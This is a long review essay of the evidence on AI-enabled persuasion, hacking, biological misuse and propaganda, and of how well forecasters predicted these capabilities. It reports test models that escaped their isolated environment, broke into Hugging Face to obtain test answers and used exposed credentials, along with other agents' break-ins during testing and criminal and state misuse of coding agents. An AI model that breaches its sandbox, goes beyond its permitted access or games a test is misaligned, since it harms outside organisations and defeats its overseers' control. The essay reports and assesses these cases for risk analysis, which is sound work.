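Persuasion trials are cheaper than laboratory trials because participants need only a screen and a few minutes, so researchers have run much larger ones. In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* in *Science*. Their three experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 19 models that tried to change opinions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of people a model had tried to persuade with those of a control group.

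The average shift was a little over nine points. Everyone could have moved from 45 to 54, or a few people could have moved a long way while most stayed put, so the figure is not the percentage of people who changed sides.

A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the shift in their views remained, so an initial shift of nine points would have shrunk to three or four. This is impressive for a conversation of about nine minutes, but some of the shift would have happened without any conversation. Talking with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message, so the message alone achieved around two-thirds as much.

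The researchers also varied what they did to the models, to find out what made them persuasive.

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | About 1.6 points more |
| Extra training specifically to persuade | Up to 51% more |
| An instruction to fill the conversation with facts | Up to 27% more |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | Less than 1 point more |

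The last row is evidence against Russell's warning to senators about disinformation tailored to each voter. Models can tailor their arguments, but in these experiments tailored arguments were only slightly more persuasive than good general ones. Tailoring might have a larger effect with richer personal data than a questionnaire provides.

The extra training raises a different worry because it doesn't require a leading model. AISI, several of whose researchers worked on the study, notes that a small open-source model trained to persuade could rival much larger commercial ones. Someone could therefore build a persuasive chatbot that isn't subject to OpenAI's or Google's safeguards.

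When the researchers combined the most effective methods, opinions moved by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The model made about 22 checkable claims in each conversation, and around 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% across the models and methods in general. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. One likely explanation is that a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones, though the experiments don't establish this.

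Opinions about real candidates can be harder to move. Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots before three national elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted by around ten points. Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates, which probably left the chatbots less to add. Even so, the 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect researchers had measured for political advertisements in the previous two presidential elections.

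### Whether any of this is superhuman

These figures cannot show that AI is superhuman at persuasion, because no human persuaders competed against the models in the experiments. A fair test of whether a model fits Altman's phrase would give it and the best human persuaders the same audience, subject and time, and require the model to win clearly. It would also measure opinions again some weeks later, since people may give way only to end the conversation.

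*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger, Francesco Salvi and colleagues, directly compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders. People answered quiz questions while either the model or another person tried to steer them towards a particular answer, right or wrong. They chose the answer the model promoted 67.5% of the time and the answer the human promoted 59.9% of the time. The human persuaders could earn bonuses for success, but they were ordinary online workers with no particular skill at persuasion.

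Linch argued in 2026 that AI had also overtaken professionals at persuasion in laboratory settings. If so, it has passed the median professional on Linch's scale, but the evidence does not yet show that it matches the best humans. A trained negotiator with weeks to build trust, or a preacher with a loyal congregation, is much harder to match than a stranger in a chat window.

Models already have a breadth of knowledge that no person could match. Hardly anyone could argue competently about 707 political issues at a moment's notice, with 22 checkable claims in a single short conversation. As with the virology questions, the model gains a great deal from having read more than any specialist could. With enough small conversations, this breadth might matter more than winning over the most stubborn sceptic. But Altman's post suggested a much more dramatic effect than a nine-point shift that mostly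 fades within a month, and no published result comes near what the post suggested.

### People who need not listen

Participants in these experiments agree to take part, receive payment and stay to the end. Campaigns lack these advantages, because most people ignore political messages and many would close the window as soon as a chatbot brought up immigration.

Suppose a campaign invites a million people to talk with its chatbot and 1% of them have a full conversation. If their views shift by nine points and 40% of that shift lasts a month, those 10,000 people end up 3.6 points from where they started. Averaged over the million, the lasting shift is 0.036 points. Doubling the chatbot's effect on each person would raise that average less than getting another 2% of the people invited to have a full conversation.

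Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in a paper on how to assess the threat that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies. In two experiments with 10,417 people, they found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once voters had seen them. They estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. However, traditional campaigns are much easier to expand. CSIS makes the same point about propaganda in general, noting that a model can write any amount of it but doesn't supply an audience.

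This reassurance holds only if a campaign has to push the chatbot on people, and many voters now seek one out themselves. AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research the 2024 general election in the week before the vote. If a popular assistant were slanted and had the same effect on all of them, the average lasting shift in the example above would be about half a point, enough to decide a close contest. Altman's later worry about one model subtly influencing everybody fits this route much better than it fits a troll farm.

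So far, ordinary chatbot use looks fairly harmless. In a separate experiment, AISI compared people who used a chatbot to research political issues with people who searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. AISI cautions that other studies have found more misinformation. Its experiment also used assistants set up to answer questions, so it didn't test what would happen if their owner wanted them to persuade people.

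### People hacking with AI

Researchers have run similar comparisons with human hackers, though the best-known early one was small. In 2024 Meta asked 62 of its employees to attempt hacking exercises, first without AI and then with its model Llama 3 405B. Some worked in offensive security, and others had technical jobs but little hacking experience. *CyberSecEval 3* reported no statistically significant improvement. Because everyone used the AI second, practice or tiredness could have hidden an effect or created a false one. The model is also far weaker than those of 2026.

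A better-designed trial would still be useful for attacks in which people do much of the work, such as a fraud that depends on a convincing phone call. It could also show how much skill someone needs to start an agent on an attack, and so how many people could launch one. But tests of the agent by itself, like AISI's, matter much more for a break-in that the agent can complete alone.

In such cases, including a human participant may make the result less informative. In the study of computer-based biology tasks, AI made novices about four times as accurate, but the models often did better alone than the novices using them. A trial of novice hackers could likewise show modest uplift from a model that would have broken in sooner on its own.

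This is also why trials cannot show whether dangerous hacking or biology capabilities arrived first. A biology trial has to include people, who are slow and make mistakes, while a hacking test can leave them out. AISI's simulated networks had nobody guarding them, so it makes sense to add human defenders to such tests. An experiment in which human security teams, some with their own AI and some without, tried to stop an AI attacker would measure something that neither a test of the AI alone nor an ordinary uplift trial can.

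## Recorded attacks and misuse

AI has clearly done more real-world harm through hacking than through biology or persuasion. Since 2025, criminals and spies have used AI agents to break into companies and governments and steal their data. No one is publicly known to have used AI to carry out a biological attack, and most of the AI propaganda that developers have uncovered reached few people.

Even in hacking, no recorded case comes near the severe harms that Shevlane and colleagues described in 2023, such as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The largest theft took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and experts disagree about how much AI contributed to it.

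### From extortion to espionage

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal then threatened to publish the data. Claude helped break in, chose which files to take, and read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Criminals had been using chatbots to write phishing emails for some time, but here an agent took part in nearly every stage of the crime.

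Three months later, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it blamed on a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations in finance, technology, manufacturing and government, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators*. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. Only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

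The 80 to 90% figure is AI's share of the labour, which may be quite different from its share of the harm. Suppose a gang that robs ten companies a month by hand starts using AI and robs twelve. The AI may do 90% of the work in all twelve robberies, but only two of them happened because of it. If the robber is instead a beginner who could not have robbed anyone without AI, all twelve happened because of it. A developer can estimate the labour from its logs, but to estimate the harm it has to guess what the attackers would have done without AI.

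### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they aren't typical of misuse in general.

| Attackers | Scale | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Ran phishing campaigns, sorted stolen data, and rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it |
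| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Many thefts, one of which took data from about 200 customers of a software provider | Nearly all the work in the theft from the provider |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month |
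| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 entered | Helped to write the attack tools and build a site for looking up a political movement's supporters by name |

The activist, working alone with stolen access to Claude, broke into the systems of political parties and other organisations and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. This is the most worrying case for anyone who expects the skill needed for an attack to limit the number of attackers. Anthropic argues that investigators can no longer tell from an attack's sophistication whether a government or an individual is behind it.

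Attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. AI made these methods faster and cheaper. In one break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from them. A person directed every step of several of the most serious breaches, so how much an AI does by itself is a poor guide to the damage.

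Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its strongest families of models, and credits its safeguards. If that is right, the attackers used weaker models, and the recorded attacks fall well short of what the best models could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's reports on its own customers. Anthropic has an interest in looking vigilant, and outsiders can't inspect the accounts it banned. Some details have independent support. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described the same method that suspected Russian spies had used to attack guests on hotel wifi.

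Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a broader set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) were used to make offensive tools such as malware with AI. The figure covers only the hackers Anthropic caught, and it doesn't show what proportion of all hackers use AI or how many of the tools worked.

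Governments have drawn similar conclusions. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned business leaders that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. Their statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), said that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

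The agencies have access to secret intelligence, which gives their judgement some weight, but they described no incidents and gave no figures. They also didn't define what would happen within months, so nobody can score the warning as a forecast. They advised installing security updates faster, replacing outdated systems and limiting who can reach important ones. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but it is sensible against attackers who use old methods faster.

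### Break-ins by models under test

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) then revealed that the agent had been running on OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability and had made them less likely to refuse so that it could measure their full ability. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

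Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services.

No human attacker chose Hugging Face as a target, which makes this the clearest case of an AI carrying out a break-in. The incident is strong evidence that the capability exists. It also partly answers the objection that nobody was guarding the simulated networks in AISI's tests, because Hugging Face had defenders and the models still reached its main database before the team shut them out. The known damage was small, however. The public could not use these models with their refusals reduced, so the incident is weak evidence about how often criminals can get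 hold of the capability.

The disclosure led other developers to check their records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving real organisations. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September, which its first search had missed, and that a much wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more. The fourth incident happened in January and went unnoticed until August, according to Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident*. A list of known break-ins by Claude would have omitted it for those seven months, even though Anthropic had the transcript.

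### The Binance theft

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) traces the attack to June 2026, when a Binance engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for work, with a fake job offer. After several interviews they asked him to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later they emptied the exchange's wallets.

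*How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the attackers moved the money in as little as 20 minutes. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, alongside the fake interviews and malicious downloads. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tooling was the only new element, and said of the other steps that "none of it required a model" (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, The Jerusalem Post). On this view, the theft shows that a company's own AI tools give intruders another way to move around inside it.

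In *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, Constantin (2026) reports that other experts suspect the hackers used their own AI, possibly to research targets and deceive employees. Nobody has confirmed this, despite the headline. Eric Jardine of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told Sabin that a computer must have carried out the transactions because no person could have approved them so quickly. An ordinary script could have been that fast, so the speed of the theft doesn't show that the hackers used AI.

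Segal has the better case on the public evidence, because a patient team could have carried out every known step without its own language model. But attackers research their targets on their own computers, which investigators rarely get to examine, so AI may have saved the hackers months of work or none.

### Biology

Evidence about biological misuse is easy to overstate because it covers everything from asking a model about a dangerous virus to working towards a weapon to hurting people. Such questions are common and usually innocent, and the public record contains no case of biological misuse involving AI in which people were hurt.

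In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases of people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed that no company had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

| Subject of the research | What Claude did | Effect of Anthropic's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | Edited research documents, after the filters had stopped it from helping with a grant application | Blocked the original requests |
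| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped to plan studies, analyse data and write up results | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | None |
| Animal venoms, mainly as a source of medicines | Helped to build a catalogue and a program for designing new molecules | Little |
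| Redesigned toxins, in a national research programme | Helped with the designs and wrote deliberately vague progress reports | Little |

All five cases were dual-use research by working scientists, and none is a proven attempt to make a weapon. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm. The chikungunya project was the most suspicious, because a military institute was going to carry it out and the researchers reached Claude through a service that hid their location. But vaccine developers also study how viruses become more dangerous, and people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude have an ordinary reason to hide where they are.

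The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* overstates the evidence by referring to "several potential plots". Anthropic wrote in its report that it could not determine whether the research was legitimate, as the article notes, and that the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

A wider search produced similar results. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

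These users also differed from the people Amodei seemed to worry about most in 2023, when he described scarce expertise as a protection against attack. They already had the expertise, and some apparently had access to high-security laboratories and live viruses. Trials of novices are weak evidence of what AI does for such people. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude had provided mostly clerical help. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a scientist considerable time but doesn't give a laboratory a new ability.

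Filters probably explain some of the gap between the knowledge models contain and what people have done with them, but not all of it, because attackers can use other models. The service behind the chikungunya requests began using a rival's model for questions that Claude would refuse, and Anthropic could not see the answers. The service's operator also regained access to Claude within days of the first ban.

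No AI-enabled biological attack is known, but one could have happened without being recognised. Anthropic points out that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. Amodei gave the same time frame in 2023. The 70% figure combines experts who think the danger has arrived with those who think it is still coming, so it is little help in determining when the danger begins.

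### Propaganda and other deception

Developers have found many influence operations that use their models, but few that reached a large audience. OpenAI's first report on the subject, in May 2024, covered five operations. OpenAI rated none of them above Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays in a single community on one platform, to Category Six, for content that provokes a government response or a call to violence.

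Anthropic used the same scale in 2026 to rate eight of the nine operations it described. It put one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. It did not rate the ninth, in which people working for Russian state media used Claude to write and edit news.

In the Category Four operation, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts daily on FM. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had set up the station in 2017, so the operation had an audience that did not depend on AI. By contrast, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hardly anyone responded to them.

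The ratings are low partly because Anthropic often sees an operation while people are still building it, and may ban the accounts before they attract followers. The ratings also measure only how far content spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no evidence that AI-made disinformation measurably changed the result of the 2024 US election, though it lacked the data to rule out an effect. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers rated on its platforms during that year's major elections.

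The witnesses who warned the Senate in 2023 about that election were right that people would make political fakes with AI, but there is little sign that the fakes had the effects the witnesses feared. A covert campaign that changed a few votes in a close race would be very hard to detect, so the evidence counts against a large effect much more than against a small one.

Commercial deception has found a more receptive audience. According to Anthropic, a Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fictitious people on a network of dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and hired real people to make the video calls that Claude couldn't. Over two weeks in April 2026, the fictitious people chatted with at least 25,000 users, who had to pay once they ran out of free messages. Unlike the readers of a fake news site, these users had come looking for conversation. Which prediction the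 case supports depends on how it is classified. The British assessors of 2023 would have counted it as fraud, a digital risk, while others might call it persuasion.

Families have also sued developers over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in companion chatbots. These cases did not involve a propaganda campaign.

### Why counting incidents misleads

A simple count would show far more hacking incidents than biological ones, partly because hacking is easier to detect. Hacking was also common before AI, and computers record much of what an intruder does. Axios reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events after a break-in to its systems. A scientist who asks a model for advice and then works in a laboratory leaves no comparable record. Companies may also have to tell customers about stolen data, whereas governments with secret weapons programmes won't disclose them.

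Each developer sees only its own users. Anthropic cannot track an influence operation once the content leaves its platform, and it learned of the one in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, there may be nobody monitoring what they do. Comparing developers by the number of cases they report would make those that investigate thoroughly and publish their findings appear to have more misuse than those that do neither.

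Public databases have a different weakness: they can include incidents that involved AI but weren't caused by it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from news reports and uses AI to summarise them. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) says AI enabled attacks in a year when thieves stole over $600 million in cryptocurrency. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes a case in which a company had used AI to check software and it missed a flaw that a human reviewer might also have missed.

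The monitor also has a page on successful defence, the OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), which repeats a claim that Binance's AI had blocked $10.53 billion in risky funds. Adding up the sums on these pages would therefore mix money that AI may have helped to steal with money that it reportedly protected. Whether AI-enabled theft came to $6 billion in 2026 depends almost entirely on how one classifies a single attack.

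The most serious limitation of incident records is that they reveal little about the risk of rare disasters. If the chance of an AI-enabled biological attack is *p* each year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of three years without an attack is 97% if the annual risk is 1%, and still 73% if it is 10%, so three such years do little to show which risk the world faces. If an attack would kill a million people, the lower risk amounts to an average of 10,000 deaths a year and the higher one to 100,000, but an incident database would show zero in both cases until the first attack.

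## How forecasters did when they gave numbers

Estimates of the probability of an unprecedented disaster rest largely on judgement, because there are no past cases to count. Since 2022, several groups of forecasters have made numerical forecasts of what AI would be able to do and how much harm might follow, and enough of their questions now have answers to check their judgement. They usually underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests. In biology, they also overestimated how many beginners would succeed in a laboratory with a model's help.

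Most of the surveys asked about each danger separately, so anyone interested in the order has to compare answers to different questions.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest that ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics, as well as superforecasters, whose forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate. Participants made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another to change their forecasts.

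By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
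| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a 9.7% chance and specialists 24.6%. All four surprises were in the same direction, which suggests a shared mistake rather than bad luck. Anyone who underestimated the general progress of language models would have got all four wrong, so they shouldn't be counted as independent mistakes.

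The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They were also too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did worse than two simple rules, extending the current trend and assuming that nothing would change. The questions suited these rules, because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, though there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

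None of the four AI questions was about a dangerous capability. The tournament came closer with its questions about engineered pathogens, although these covered any cause, with or without AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the median probabilities that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period:

| Type of pathogen | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
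|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered | Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Natural | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Natural | Specialists | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

The two groups disagreed about which risk was greater, as well as how large each was. Superforecasters thought a natural pandemic on this scale was twice as likely as an engineered one by 2030, while specialists thought the engineered one was slightly more likely. Only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity, so a different 14 could easily have given different figures. The groups were even further apart on human extinction from an engineered pathogen, for which *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports a median of 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among biology experts.

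The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about long-term risks. The specialists did better on AI, but that is not a strong reason to side with them on those risks, since someone who foresaw the maths results may have no special insight into pandemics.

### Test scores in the AI Digest survey

A later survey included direct questions about hacking and coding. AI Digest (2025), an online publication that tracks AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Respondents came mostly through social media and a newsletter and weren't a cross-section of experts. Of the 73% with some professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

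People with such views might be expected to overestimate progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer chores) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
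| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Forecasters made by far their largest error on hacking. Their median forecasts put the score on Cybench, a hacking test, 26 points below the score on SWE-bench Verified, but it finished one point above. Although a point doesn't represent the same amount of skill on both tests, the forecasters had seen what each test contained and still misjudged the final scores.

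The highest Cybench result came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks it attempted; a score of 62% would have meant solving about 24. Few respondents explained their forecasts, but Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the error among those who did. Some focused on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. This second group may have judged the technology correctly but misjudged what companies would disclose, which is a risk whenever a question depends on what companies choose to publish.

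Part of the error came from the survey. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that US government testers had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

Forecasters were slightly too optimistic about coding. Some argued that companies train their models to do well on SWE-bench Verified because they like to quote their scores on it when announcing models. Others thought scores tend to climb quickly to the ceiling once they pass the halfway point. Both arguments were sensible, and Epoch AI found it a little puzzling that the score didn't get closer to 90%.

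The baseline for coding was also in dispute. OpenAI announced o3 during the survey with a score of 71.7%, but AI Digest excluded it because the model had five tries at each problem. The best single-try score that December was 62%. Measured from 62%, the best coding score rose by 19 points in 2025, about twice the nine-point gain measured from o3's score.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, mostly erred in the opposite direction from the median. When she reviewed her answers in Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every test except FrontierMath, where o3 jumped to 24% about a week after she submitted her forecast.

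### Scoring the danger levels

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings in four categories by the end of 2025. The answers were closer to forecasts of dangerous capabilities, but the two accounts of the survey disagree about the starting ratings. AI Digest lists CBRN weapons as Low and hacking as Medium, while Epoch AI lists the reverse. OpenAI's (2025) report on its o3-mini model, published eleven days after the survey closed, supports Epoch AI's version, with CBRN rated Medium and hacking Low.

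The Brier score is a common way to mark forecasts like these. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast therefore scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that CBRN would rise to High. OpenAI declared CBRN High in July 2025, so the median forecast scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49.

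| Change in rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, Low to Medium | 60% | Happened | 0.16 |
| CBRN, Medium to High | 30% | Happened | 0.49 |
| Autonomy, Low to Medium | 65% | Happened | 0.12 |
| Persuasion, Medium to High | 40% | No answer | None |

The three scores for the median forecasts average 0.26, very slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

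That verdict depends on how the CBRN question was resolved. OpenAI replaced the category in April 2025 with a narrower one for biology and chemistry, and AI Digest at first expected to declare the question ambiguous, but Epoch AI later reported the answer as yes. Without this question, the average falls to 0.14, which is respectable. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, especially since all three came out the same way. A forecaster could have done well by expecting every rating to rise.

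Epoch AI concludes that respondents underestimated how much models could help novices make weapons. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they misjudged OpenAI's ratings, because respondents were predicting what OpenAI would report, and OpenAI declared the High level only as a precaution. A respondent who answered 30% because they doubted that models would help novices lost points on the rating but may have been right about the models.

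The answers on persuasion and CBRN can be compared to see which capability forecasters expected first, because both categories started at Medium and both questions asked about High. The median forecaster thought persuasion was more likely to reach High, at 40% against 30%. This is one of the few numerical forecasts of the early idea that persuasion would become dangerous before biology. Nobody can score the persuasion forecast, because OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025. Its Brier score would have been 0.36 if the rating had risen to High and 0.16 if it hadn't.

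The 60% forecast for hacking was for a step from Low to Medium, so it doesn't belong in this comparison. A respondent could think that step likely and still expect hacking to reach High last.

### Epidemic risk and the virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a more detailed study of biological risk, with 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do.

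The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026.

These two numbers reveal something about how soon the experts expected AI to do this. A consistent forecaster's overall risk can't be lower than the chance that the assumption comes true multiplied by the risk if it does. If *q* is the chance that AI matches the virologists by early 2026, then:

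0.3% ≥ *q* × 1.5%, so *q* ≤ 20%

Group medians needn't follow this rule exactly, but the result fits the dates participants gave. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute thought models had probably also reached a second listed ability, strong performance on long written questions about making biological threats.

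The forecast was off by five years, which is a bad miss, and worse than the Cybench miss because these participants included specialists in the subject of the test. This doesn't necessarily mean that the yearly risk of an epidemic is now 1.5%. When the experts imagined AI matching the best virologists, they may have assumed it would also have advanced greatly in every other part of biology. If the test was easier for AI than they expected, passing it was a weaker sign of danger.

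Later forecasts suggest that people did discount it. Before the results of the novice laboratory trial came out, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters a slightly broader question about an outbreak in 2028, which also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, although o3 had passed the virology test months earlier. The group had a different mix of people, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But if forecasters had believed that the test score implied a fivefold increase in risk, the increase should still have been visible.

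The outcome in 2028 will be little help in judging which figure was better. If there is no such epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% gets a Brier score of 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% gets 0.000225, both nearly perfect. For risks this small, scores become useful only when forecasters answer many similar questions.

The experts also considered safeguards, which most of the early warnings had left vague. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. With strong protections against misuse of AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. Policymakers could take real encouragement from this drop, but the figures are rough. The experts put the risk a quarter of a percentage point higher if AI had merely done very well on a troubleshooting test than if half of non-experts could make a live virus,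 though a difference that small means little.

### What forecasters expected in the laboratory

The experts erred in the other direction when forecasting a laboratory trial. Before anyone had seen the results of Active Site's trial, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
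|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. The median forecast implied that about 21 of the 77 novices with AI would finish, and four did.

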